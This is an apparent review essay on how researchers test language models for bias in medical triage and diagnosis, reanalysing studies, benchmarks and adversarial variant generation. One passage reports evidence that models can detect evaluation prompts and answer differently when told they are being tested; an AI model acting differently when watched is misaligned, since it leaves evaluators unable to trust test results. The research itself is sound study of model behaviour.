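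### Children in the emergency department

Aljohani and colleagues studied ten open models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. They had each model score 352 records from a paediatric emergency department on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale that American hospitals use, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Their prompt named race, language, insurance, housing and other attributes and told the model not to use them.

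For each phrase, they calculated the change from the model's answer to the base case:

> ΔESIᵢⱼ = ŷᵢⱼ − ŷᵢ₀

where ŷᵢ₀ is the model's score for base case i and ŷᵢⱼ is its score after the addition of phrase j. A positive number means that the phrase made the case seem less urgent, which they call an undertriage shift. The name is a little misleading, because the comparison is with the model's own first answer and not with the correct level. If the first answer was too urgent, an "undertriage shift" may correct it.

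The researchers switched off the models' randomness and ran every case five times to check that the answers stayed the same. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers every time, and two nearly did. The tenth, a version of Google's medical model MedGemma, gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4 percent of cases, so the researchers dropped it.

The remaining models varied widely. Phrases about race or language changed 5 percent of the scores from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on triage cases, 19 percent of those from the original Qwen2.5-7B, and 53 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They changed 72 percent of the scores from one of the larger MedGemma models, mostly by more than one level. Neither size nor medical training reliably made a model more stable.

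It would be a mistake to read these figures as rates of bias. The study has no neutral control, and phrases that describe the most ordinary patient also changed many answers. The original Qwen model shows this well:

| Phrase added | Less urgent | More urgent | Net shift towards less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.4 points |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | −8.2 points |
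| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 17.1 points |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 9.4 points |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6 points |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% | −13.1 points |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 points |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 points |

Whether this model rates uninsured children as more urgent depends on the comparison. Relative to the base case, it rated children labelled "uninsured" as less urgent on balance, by 9.4 points. But it rated commercially insured children as less urgent by 17.1 points, so uninsured children were 7.7 points more urgent than commercially insured ones. Comparing two labels is fairer, because both variants have an extra line of the same kind. On that basis, the model rated children who needed an interpreter as more urgent by 17.6 points and homeless children by 30.7 points, while the gap between Black and White children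 was only 0.3 points.

Fine-tuning reduced the insurance gap to 4.5 points and the language gap to about 1 point. A model could achieve this by ignoring everything in the added block, so Aljohani and colleagues also added phrases that ought to change the answer. When the phrase described a child having a seizure on arrival, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case. This check, called a positive control, takes little effort, and other studies should include it.

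The results also depend heavily on the choice of base cases. Race and language phrases changed only 26 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's scores on 245 cases in the style of the ESI training handbook, half the rate on hospital records. The fine-tuned model also did well on the handbook-style cases, but its training data included 245 cases in that style, so it may have seen some of them.

### What crossed designs add

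In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They combined two values each of sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and insurance to make 32 versions of each of 19 cases. They ran every version 25 times on each model, which gave 45,600 answers.

The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The gap was 1.1 points for ethnic minorities and 0.8 points for people with low incomes. The insurance gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though most of it came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a possible refusal of care, since Chinese hospitals risk losing money on patients who cannot pay. They may be right, but a referral can also get a patient to a better-equipped hospital, and the rate alone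 does not distinguish the two. Unlike Omar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found no difference in advanced imaging for any attribute.

They also found that averages can hide large effects in single cases. For a clinic patient whose most likely diagnosis was anxiety or a panic attack, Qwen listed that diagnosis among its top three in 98 percent of answers when the patient had only primary schooling and in 31 percent when the patient had a degree. But no group consistently got worse diagnoses across the 19 cases.

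The eating-disorder study by McCalla and colleagues uses every combination of two genders, four ethnic groups, three age groups, and two values each for income, English proficiency and urban or non-urban residence, which gives 192 patient descriptions. It places each one above a clear case of anorexia and above an ambiguous one, in three writing styles, for a total of 1,152 vignettes. The models had to name a single diagnosis.

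When the case was clear, the description of the patient made almost no difference, and practically every answer was anorexia. The ambiguous cases were very different:

| Patient | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |

Asian patients received an anorexia diagnosis in 46.4 percent of answers. The abstract's claim that Black patients were over six times more likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis is based on an odds ratio. The ratio of the percentages is 2.5, still a large difference.

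Crossing race with gender shows that even this summary is misleading. Among men, Black patients had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White patients had, so the overall gap comes entirely from women. In 720 answers about White women, the ten model configurations never diagnosed depression, while the other figures imply a rate of around 90 percent for Black women. Such a sharp difference is surprising from models that otherwise agreed only moderately on the ambiguous cases. Before accepting it, one would want to check the clinical text for an accidental difference, which anyone can do because McCalla and colleagues have published all the vignettes.

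The study also leaves unclear which patients got the wrong diagnosis. One ambiguous case describes social withdrawal, flat emotions and a recent stressful event, and the patient denies any preoccupation with food or weight, so depression is a reasonable diagnosis. The invariance assumption still holds, because the same symptoms should lead to the same diagnosis whatever the patient's ethnicity, but the study cannot show whether the models missed anorexia in Black women or depression in White women. The requirement to give only one diagnosis probably exaggerates the gaps as well, as McCalla and colleagues acknowledge. A model that assigns two diagnoses almost equal probability has to pick one, so a small effect from a label can change the answer.

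### Why more care can still be bias

Studies with stated labels often find that the labels lead models to recommend more care, although discussions of bias in medicine usually concern patients who get too little. Besides the results for homeless patients and those who need an interpreter, Wong found that a stated sign of low income raised emergency room referrals by 13 to 50 percentage points in three models. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, found that labels for homelessness and low income raised mental health referrals in gastroenterology cases.

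Extra care can harm the patient. An unnecessary admission or invasive procedure carries medical risks. A patient with back pain who is sent for a psychiatric assessment may reasonably feel insulted, and a doctor who reads the referral may start to look for a psychological cause and miss a physical one. Omar and colleagues worry that such recommendations could stigmatise patients and deepen their mistrust of doctors. In triage, moving one patient up the queue also makes others wait longer.

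Some of the extra caution may be justified. Homeless patients are often sicker than their symptoms suggest and have nowhere to recover, so a doctor might sensibly admit them sooner, and poor access to care can justify sending someone to the emergency department. But these arguments apply only to particular labels and questions, and they do not justify a mental health assessment for a bisexual patient who has hurt his back lifting a box.

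Models recommend more of some kinds of care for marginalised patients and less of others. In Omar and colleagues' results, they recommended fewer tests for low-income patients and more hospital admissions for homeless patients. The preprint also averages urgency, testing and treatment into a single "invasiveness" score, so too few tests and too much treatment can cancel out. It is better to report each outcome separately and show whether patients received more or less of it.

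To call a difference over-treatment or under-treatment, a researcher needs to know the right answer, or at least whether the model's usual answer is too cautious. Nastasi and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often sent people with low-risk chest pain to the emergency department. If a model sends low-risk patients from every group there too often, a group it sends less often may be getting better advice.

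In some areas the expected bias does not appear. Doctors in the United States have long given Black patients less pain relief than White patients with similar pain. Young and Matthews looked for the same pattern in 17 models, using both stated labels and names. None of their 1,386 comparisons across the wider set of models remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients. Their estimates for opioids were less precise than those for pain ratings, and in the first part of the study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The models differed widely in how often they gave the high opioid dose to the White man used as the reference patient, from 6 to 93 percent of answers depending on the model and its settings, so a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's pain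 treatment far more than the patient's race does.

### The trouble with a conspicuous label

Stated labels make the cause of any difference beyond chance clear. They are also easy to insert, and a model can almost certainly understand a label like "uninsured". They work even for attributes that are hard to imply, such as sexual orientation, which a first name or ZIP code would not convey.

A bare label stands out in a vignette. Doctors often open a case with the patient's age and sex, and American doctors have often added race, but doctors don't usually mention that a man with back pain is heterosexual. McCalla and colleagues begin one vignette with "an adolescent woman from a low-income background who identifies as Black", then state where she lives and how well she speaks English, all before any symptom. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that real notes may express such facts more subtly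 than the phrases they used.

A conspicuous label might exaggerate the measured bias. People usually mention things because they matter, and a model trained on human writing may treat an odd detail as a hint. The preprint by Omar and colleagues lists five example cases in which most of the models began to recommend a mental health assessment after a label was added. In four of the five, "heterosexual" was one of the labels that had this effect. Any mention of sexuality in a case about back pain or vomiting may have made the models look for a psychological problem, which is a more plausible explanation than prejudice against heterosexual people. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LGBTQIA+ labels still led to more recommendations than "heterosexual" did. But it does mean that the gap between "gay" and "heterosexual" is a better measure of bias than the gap between "gay" and no label.

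A conspicuous label might also hide bias. Developers train models to be careful about race and other protected attributes, and Young and Matthews point out that an explicit label may trigger a cautious answer where an indirect cue would not. A model could then treat patients labeled "Black" and "White" identically in a test but still respond to a name or dialect in a real record. Because the two effects act in opposite directions and probably differ between attributes, no simple correction can convert results from stated labels into estimates for ordinary clinical notes.

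## Benchmarks that rewrite exam questions and published cases

Exam questions come with an answer key, so a researcher who adds a cue to one can see whether the model's answer became wrong, not just whether it changed. Most studies with stated labels could not show this. Several teams have built benchmarks, or large sets of test items, this way, often from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In many of these benchmarks, a language model writes the cue into the patient's story, whereas a template only has a slot for a label.

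Rewriting can make a cue less conspicuous, but it loses the main strength of a template, which is that only the cue changes. A model that adds a patient's background may also change the length, the tone or even a clinical fact, so researchers have to check that the answer key still applies.

### From exam question to test item

A full pipeline has six steps:

1. Collect questions with a known answer.
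2. Drop those in which the attribute could change the answer.
3. Remove any demographic details from the rest, which leaves the base cases.
4. Have a language model write the cue into each base case, once for each group.
5. Check that the original answer is still correct for every variant.
6. Give all the versions to the models under test and compare their accuracy by group.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, followed all six. They started with 1,273 exam questions and used fixed rules and GPT-4o to drop those that had no patient, needed an image, or had a diagnosis that might depend on an attribute such as sex or race. This left 801. Language models then wrote six variants of each: Black and White, female and male, low income and high income. Four reviewers, two with medical training, examined the 4,806 variants and edited fewer than 100.

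Other benchmarks use a simpler process. *DiversityMedQA* (2024), an early example, changes the patient's gender or ethnicity in MedQA questions, for instance by adding that the patient is of African descent. It keeps only the questions whose correct answer stays the same.

The usual measure is an accuracy gap, the signed difference between two groups in the share of correct answers. The gap can be small even when the flip rate is high, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

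### How a model screens cues for relevance

The invariance assumption depends on dropping the right questions, which takes clinical judgement. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the instructions they gave language models for this task. They were studying whether background details in the text of exam questions with images help models guess the answer.

The process starts with a search for words that might describe a patient's background. This search also finds "white" in "white-cell count" and "black" in "black stool", so a language model removes the false matches. The language model also checks the questions without a match for cues the search missed. A model then gives each real cue one of five labels: incidental, legitimate prior, essential, high-risk conflict or unsafe.

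The instructions don't define these labels, but the first three are easy to illustrate. A patient's ethnicity is incidental if he broke his wrist in a fall. Recent residence in a malaria region is a legitimate prior for a patient with a fever because it makes malaria more likely. A patient's job is essential if the question asks which substance at work damaged his lungs. The other two labels apparently mark cues that are risky to edit, but how they differ is unclear.

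The instructions also require a model to exclude a cue if the question needs it, if adding or removing it could change the standard of care, or if it is closely tied to factors such as infection risk, delayed care or a workplace hazard. The last rule would exclude homelessness in a patient with frostbite.

One instruction tells the screening model not to assume that an uninsured patient has delayed getting care. This keeps the screening consistent, but the model under test can still infer a delay, which may change its answer. A cue that passes the screen can therefore convey more than the intended attribute.

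Wang and colleagues ended up with 302 questions from which they could safely remove or generalise a cue. Medical experts checked 50 of these edits and judged all of them valid, though this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. Removing the cues changed accuracy by an average of at most 1.3 points in each of the four model families. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the set as a test of demographic bias, because they built it to find shortcuts to the answer.

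Strict screening also limits which biases a benchmark can detect. If a team drops every question where ancestry might matter, the benchmark can't show whether a model suggests sickle cell disease far too often for Black patients in the cases where that error is most likely.

### Cultural cues in 150 exam questions

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, tested whether naming a patient's culture has a different effect from describing it. They took 150 MedQA questions and had a language model write in cues for three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. Each question has three versions per group:

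- The identifier-only version names the group, as in "a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city".
- The context-only version adds a circumstance, such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque.
- The combined version does both.

Each of the 150 original questions has nine variants, one for each combination of three groups and three versions, for a total of 1,350. The originals and 150 neutral controls bring the benchmark to 1,650 items. Each neutral control adds the sentence "The patient arrived with a family member and provided ID at registration." A clinician reviewed every culturally altered question and confirmed that the correct answer had not changed.

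GPT-5.2, the strongest general model that OpenAI offered at the time, got 92.67 percent of the original questions right and 90.67 percent of the neutral controls. Its accuracy on the cultural variants, when it had to give only the letter of its answer, was:

| Cue | Indigenous Canadian | Middle Eastern Muslim | Southeast Asian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 90.00% | 90.00% | 91.33% | 90.44% |
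| Context only | 89.33% | 90.67% | 92.00% | 90.67% |
| Combined | 87.33% | 85.33% | 86.67% | 86.44% |

The identifier-only average is 0.2 points below the neutral control, which is less than the 0.67 points that each of the 150 questions is worth. The context-only average is the same as the neutral control. A single cultural cue therefore lowered the score about as much as a neutral remark about the registration desk did. Without the neutral control, each kind of cue would have seemed to lower the score by about 2 points.

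The combined cue lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.2 points compared with the neutral control and by 6.2 points compared with the original. Depending on the group, the model got five to eight fewer questions right than with the neutral sentence. All five models did worse on the combined version than on the neutral control for all three groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But these 15 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same 150 questions and the same rewritten text. If the rewriting made a few questions confusing, every model would lose points on them.

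The combined version is also a bigger edit than the neutral control. It changes the patient's description and adds a circumstance, while the control adds one sentence. A control with two neutral edits would show how much of the loss comes from the extra text.

### Significance claims that the counts cannot support

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri report that cultural cues affected the accuracy of every model (P < 10⁻¹⁴). They used Cochran's Q, which tests whether the share of correct answers differs when a model answers the same questions under several conditions.

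For GPT-5.2, such a P value is impossible. Cochran's Q gives its smallest P value when the wrong answers in the different versions overlap as much as the totals allow. Even then, P is about 0.02 when the original questions are compared with the three identifier-only versions, and about 0.00002 when they are compared with the three combined versions. Less overlap would raise both values. The combined result can still be significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's own confidence intervals also support a more modest conclusion, since they show significant declines on the combined version only for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma-4B.

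The drop was smaller when the models had to write a short explanation before answering. GPT-5.2 then scored 91.16 percent on both the original and the neutral questions, and averaged 88.44 percent on the combined versions. The difference of 2.7 points is about four of the 147 questions that remained after incomplete answers were removed.

Flip rates from the same runs show how much an average can hide. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, read the context-only version for Indigenous patients, its accuracy rose by 4 points, yet 26 percent of its answers changed. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri therefore also calculate a harmful flip rate:

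> harmful flip rate = questions that go from right to wrong ÷ questions that the model first got right

The figure for Llama in this condition was 11 percent. For GPT-5.2, it was 4 to 7 percent on the combined versions and at most 2.2 percent with a single cue.

The neutral control has a flip rate of exactly zero for four of the five models, including Llama, which changed between 20 and 28 percent of its answers after a single cultural cue. This is hard to believe, because the same neutral sentence did change answers when the models gave only a letter, leaving Llama with six fewer correct answers and GPT-5.2 with three fewer. Until someone repeats the neutral run, the gap between cultural and neutral flip rates is not good evidence of cultural bias.

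### Wrong answers that mention culture

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri also asked whether models go wrong because they reason about the patient's culture. They had GPT-5.2 mark every explanation that drew on the patient's identity or region. For every model, more than half of the marked explanations ended in a wrong answer. On the combined versions, 24 of GPT-5.2's 43 marked explanations did. The accuracies imply that it got only about 27 of the other 398 questions wrong, so the association is strong.

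Cultural reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model may fall back on a patient's background when the symptoms don't point to a clear answer. But when Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri read the marked cases, they found models that assumed without support that a disease was common in a group, or that a patient had a certain diet, and then overlooked more important symptoms. This supports the view that cultural reasoning contributed to at least some of the errors.

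The counts for DeepSeek-R1 must contain an error. The paper lists 210 wrong answers among the model's culture-based explanations for the combined versions, but the model's accuracy implies only 56 wrong answers in total. The paper also concludes that identifiers matter more than context, based partly on the claim that identifiers alone lower accuracy about as much as the combined cue in most models. The accuracies for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 contradict this claim, since nearly all of their loss relative to the neutral control appears only when both cues are present.

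### Small gaps in published cases

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) used published cases instead of exam questions in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*. The cases came from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a medical journal's series of difficult real cases, each with four possible answers. To build their dataset, Counterfactual Patient Variations, they collected 1,734 cases and removed those about pregnancy or women's health and those that already mentioned the patient's ethnicity. They then made male, female and gender-neutral versions of the remaining cases and added five ethnic backgrounds (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

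The differences in accuracy were small. When only gender varied, GPT-4o did 1.5 percentage points better on female than on male patients, and GPT-4 Turbo did 0.5 points better. GPT-4o also had the largest ethnic gap. Compared with cases that mentioned no ethnicity, its accuracy was 1.85 points higher for White patients and 2.31 points lower for Black patients. The reported ethnic differences are all multiples of about 0.46 points, which suggests around 216 answers for each group. If so, GPT-4o got four more questions right for White patients and five fewer for Black patients. GPT-3.5 was least accurate for White patients.

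These accuracy differences are too small and inconsistent to support Benkirane and colleagues' description of the biases as pervasive. They also base that description on the models' explanations, where they found signs of bias even when the chosen answer was correct. Further training on balanced cases reduced some gaps but sometimes created new ones between ethnic groups.

Studies that find no gap have the same problem with precision. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model, performed consistently across demographic versions of MedQA questions. But the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 5.7 points, which is larger than any of the gaps between groups just described.

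### Variants written to cause errors

Xiao and colleagues thought that Counterfactual Patient Variations showed little bias because its edits were so slight, and they set out to write variants that would reveal more. Computer scientists call such inputs adversarial because they are designed to make a model fail.

Three language-model agents write and test each variant. The first writes a description of the patient's background that is meant to provoke a biased answer. The second adds the description to the base case while trying to preserve the clinical facts. The third, GPT-4o-mini, answers the resulting question. If its answer is the same as for the base case, the variant has failed and can be revised up to twice. The final dataset includes all the variants, even those that never changed the answer.

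The accuracy gaps were far larger than in the earlier dataset:

| Comparison | Model | Counterfactual Patient Variations | AMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 points | 16.85 points |
| Male and female | GPT-4o | 1.50 points | 14.11 points |
| White and Black | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.07 points | 20.10 points |
| White and Black | GPT-4o | 4.23 points | 18.73 points |

The team later renamed the dataset FairMedQA. According to the *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* (2026), each of the 801 vignettes has its original text, a base case and six variants. Pairing every variant with its base case gives the 4,806 pairs that the team reports, although there are only 2,403 comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged patient. Xiao and colleagues tested 12 models and found gaps of 3 to 19 points between advantaged and disadvantaged patients. In the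 first version, which covered five models, the gaps ranged from just over 10 points to more than 28.

These gaps are too large to come from a handful of questions, since even 3 points is about 24 of the 801 vignettes. But the two datasets use different source questions, and FairMedQA also has longer descriptions and a search for descriptions that work. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

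Searching for successful variants raises the flip rate even when a model has no bias. Suppose any rewording, whatever it says about the patient, changes GPT-4o-mini's answer in 9 percent of cases. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one rewording changes the answer is 1 − 0.91³, or about 25 percent. The search stops at the first changed answer and counts it as a success, even though the patient's background did not cause the change.

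If the search treats Black and White patients in the same way, such accidents should lower accuracy equally for both and would not by themselves create a gap. The large gaps therefore suggest that the descriptions of disadvantaged patients caused more errors. But the agent that writes these descriptions can choose the details and has been told to provoke an error. It might give a poor patient a crowded flat, night shifts and skipped meals, all of which make some diseases more likely, and give a rich patient only a large house. Those details, rather than a prejudice about income, could then cause the model's mistake. The reviewers looked for changes of this kind, so the result depends heavily on how many they caught.

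A gap on FairMedQA shows how much accuracy a model loses when another model generates a description of a disadvantaged patient that is intended to mislead it. Developers can use this to find weak points, but it doesn't estimate how much worse the model would do for Black or poor patients in a clinic, where nobody words notes to mislead.

Rankings of models also need some caution, because the search favours descriptions that fool the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and models with similar weaknesses may look more biased than others. Xiao and colleagues chose this judge because they expected a stronger model to let through only a few variants, which would fool every model and so not distinguish between them. Reporting the gap for the unrevised first drafts would show how much the search adds to it. Running the same process on a socially neutral trait, such as the patient's hobby, would show how much a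 misleading description lowers accuracy when it has no social content.

### Open-ended answers and pronouns

Some benchmarks use open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. EquityMedQA, which Pfohl and colleagues introduced in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (2024), includes two sets of counterfactual pairs, one written by people and one with the help of a language model. Human raters have to compare the model's answers. They can accept a difference that makes medical sense, which automatic scoring doesn't allow, but their work is slow and expensive. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding that experts judged 12.6 percent of answers biased, but they don't say how many of these came from the counterfactual pairs.

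For *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made three versions of 2,000 medical questions, changing only the patient's pronouns: the original, one with "he" and "she" swapped, and one with "they". Physicians marked the decisive symptoms in each question, and the team made further copies with one of those symptoms removed. This gave about 23,000 items for each pronoun setting, or about 69,000 in total. GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning for each item, and another program scored how similar two explanations were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

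Average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86 for each of the three pronoun comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues also examined pairs with scores near the bottom 5 percent, where GPT-4.1 had stressed different symptoms, changed the order of its reasoning, added or left out a procedure, or just used a different tone. They interpret these differences as a sign that pronouns affect the model's reasoning.

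The study does not report how similar two explanations are when GPT-4.1 gets the same prompt twice, which is the comparison it needs most. If that score is also about 0.85, the pronouns had no measurable effect, and the least similar pairs would differ in these ways even with identical prompts. The averages for all three comparisons are nearly identical, as one would expect if most of the variation had nothing to do with gender.

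### What an answer key leaves out

MedQA questions have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. High scores may partly reflect memorisation, as Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. Memorisation could distort a bias test in either direction. A model that has memorised the answer may give it whoever the patient is, and so look fair. But if rewriting the question stops the model from recognising it, accuracy will fall for reasons unrelated to the patient's background. A neutral control helps with the second problem only if it changes the text as much as the cue does.

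The questions have also become easy for the best models. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, retired its MedQA benchmark because almost all new models score above 95 percent. A demographic cue is unlikely to change an answer that a model gives with high confidence. Vals AI also tested versions with the patient's race altered, and no model scored higher on them than on the originals. For OpenAI's o1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, accuracy fell significantly for every race tested, which could mean that the edit itself caused some of the drop.

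Multiple-choice options also let models answer without using the patient's details. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to guess answers without seeing the case or its image. On the JAMA Clinical Challenge, the source of Counterfactual Patient Variations, it was right 52 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected from chance. A model that relies on patterns in the options will give the same answer however the patient is described, so it will appear fair on a counterfactual test.

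The most serious limit of these benchmarks is that each question needs one right answer. Exam writers choose facts that point to a single best option, while doctors often face decisions with more than one acceptable choice. How much pain relief to give, whether to admit a patient for observation and whether to suggest a psychiatric assessment all depend partly on judgement. In Omar and colleagues' study, labels had by far their largest effect on mental health assessments, which a diagnosis benchmark would not cover. McCalla and colleagues found almost no difference between groups when a case was clearly anorexia, and very large differences when it was ambiguous. Benchmarks built from exam questions consist almost entirely of clear cases, so a small gap on them is weak evidence that a model treats patients equally when the right decision is uncertain.

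## Experiments that imply the patient's background instead of stating it

A model may show less bias when a vignette states the patient's background, so a test could find no bias in a model that would treat real patients unequally. Some researchers therefore leave the label out and let the model infer the background from a ZIP code, a language or a way of speaking. These implied cues change clinical answers, but each also changes something else about the case. When researchers have compared stated and implied cues in clinical cases, the stated cue has usually had the larger effect.

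### The guarded-answer hypothesis

According to the guarded-answer hypothesis, training against stereotypes makes a model careful when a prompt names a group, but it leaves the model's underlying associations in place. If so, implied cues should reveal more bias than stated ones.

The best evidence that models show more bias when a person's background is implied than when it is stated comes from outside medicine. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models short stories about two people and asked questions that the stories did not answer, such as which of the two has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. One version mentions an old man and a younger one, while the other says that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, the eight open-weight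 models averaged 0.05 with stated labels and 0.31 with implied ones. When the details were socially neutral, such as a blue pen, these models declined to choose at least 93 percent of the time, so the prompt format did not cause the bias.

The three closed models showed little of this pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini fell slightly. Vedula and colleagues also dropped race because the people who checked the cues could not agree which race any cue suggested.

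Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call guarded answers "performative compliance". They gave models 100 everyday moral dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the people involved or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. They then counted how often a model's decision changed in the person's favour or against them, compared with its decision without this information. Across 13 models, using the puzzle instead of stating race and gender raised the rate of changes against the person by 4.4 percentage points and the rate of changes in their favour by only 0.9 points.

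The results for each group suggest that having to solve a puzzle, rather than hidden prejudice, may make a model's decisions harsher. Net favour (the rate in favour minus the rate against) fell by 3.7 points for women and 3.2 for men, and by 3.3 points for Black people and 2.9 for White people. Only Hispanic people had a noticeably larger drop, of 5.0 points. If the labels had been suppressing prejudice, removing them should have hurt protected groups much more than men or White people. A control by Shafiei and colleagues supports the puzzle explanation for the smaller open models, where the extra reasoning explained most of the shift. In the strongest models the missing label did seem to matter, but the shifts were small, and GPT-4o's went the other way.

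Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the hypothesis to medicine in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. In one task, a model writes profiles of a white patient and a black patient, then decides which is "adherent" and which is "resistant". The question is indirect, but it names both groups and forces the model to give one of them the negative label. The task therefore can't show what a model does when a vignette doesn't state the patient's race.

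### Whether models notice a bias test

A label might also make a model cautious by revealing that the prompt is a test. Models can distinguish some tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary prompts better than chance in all six models studied. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists signs of a test that earlier research identified, including testing jargon and unusually formal exchanges. A back-pain case that mentions the patient's sexuality might look just as artificial.

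Evidence on whether noticing a test changes a model's answer is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values slant their answers. The slant shrank greatly when researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Without the note, most of the models had shown little sign of noticing the test. They could therefore reduce the slant when told about a test, but were not fully doing so already. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they remark that they are being tested.

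None of this is direct evidence that a demographic label in a medical case makes a model suspect a bias test. The guarded-answer hypothesis could still be true without that suspicion, since training could teach a model to answer cautiously in response to the word "Black" itself.

### Wealth stated and wealth implied

Wong's study of wealth and triage allows a direct comparison of stated and implied cues in a clinical case. Wong used the same headache case, answer choices and models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini) as in the study of gender.

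To test stated cues, Wong added a sentence such as "I'm uninsured" or a mention of private insurance from a job in finance, and collected 30 answers per sentence from each model. Gemini recommended the emergency room to 23 percent of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" and 73 percent of those who were uninsured or lived in public housing. Claude recommended it to 63 percent of privately insured patients and all uninsured patients.

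GPT's rates ranged from 87 percent, for a patient with two jobs and no insurance, to 100 percent, for a patient who said only that they were uninsured. Wong counts this as a weaker effect in the same direction, but both patients were uninsured, so the 13-point spread is not a gap between rich and poor.

For the implied cue, the added sentence gave only a ZIP code. Wong used census figures for median household income to choose six pairs of codes, each with a richer and a poorer area. Gemini answered 150 times for each code:

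| Area | Richer income ÷ poorer income | Emergency referrals, richer code | Emergency referrals, poorer code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 6.6 | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 points |
| Houston | 5.8 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 points |
| Bay Area | 4.6 | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 points |
| Chicago | 3.7 | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 points |
| Philadelphia | 3.2 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 points |
| Washington | 2.4 | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 points |

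Overall, Gemini sent 75.1 percent of patients from the poorer codes and 63.7 percent from the richer ones, a gap of 11.4 points that chance cannot plausibly explain. When Wong repeated the experiment with less randomness in the model's answers, the gap was 11.9 points and went in the same direction in five of the six pairs.

Gemini's 50-point spread for stated cues is the difference between its highest and lowest rates, whereas the 11.4-point figure is an average over pairs. A fairer comparison uses the difference between the highest and lowest rates among the twelve ZIP codes, which is 24 points (82 versus 58 percent). By this measure, the stated cues still had about twice the effect.

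### A ceiling in the other two models

The ZIP code made almost no difference to Claude or GPT. The gap was −0.1 points for Claude (P = 0.31) and 2.0 points for GPT (P = 0.03). GPT's rate was higher for the poorer ZIP code in only two of six pairs. Wong concludes that all three models respond to stated wealth but that only Gemini reliably infers it from a ZIP code.

The paper gives the gaps for these two models but not their referral rates. The rates can be estimated, because the same gap is more significant when nearly all the answers agree. With 80 answers for each of six codes, there are 480 answers for the richer areas and 480 for the poorer ones. If both groups have a referral rate near p, the standard error of the gap is

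> √(2p(1 − p) ÷ 480)

For GPT, a gap of 2.0 points with a P value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.9 points, and therefore a referral rate of about 98 percent. A rate of 2 percent would also fit the formula, but GPT sent at least 87 percent of patients under every stated cue. For Claude, a gap of 0.1 points at a referral rate of 80 percent would give a P value of about 0.97. The reported value of 0.31 makes sense only if nearly every answer was the same. If one of the 960 answers did not recommend the emergency room, the P value would be 0.32.

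A single exception from a poorer code would also explain why none of Claude's six pairs went in the predicted direction, since five would be ties at 100 percent and the sixth would go the opposite way. In the gender study, too, Claude and GPT sent every 38-year-old of unstated gender to the emergency room.

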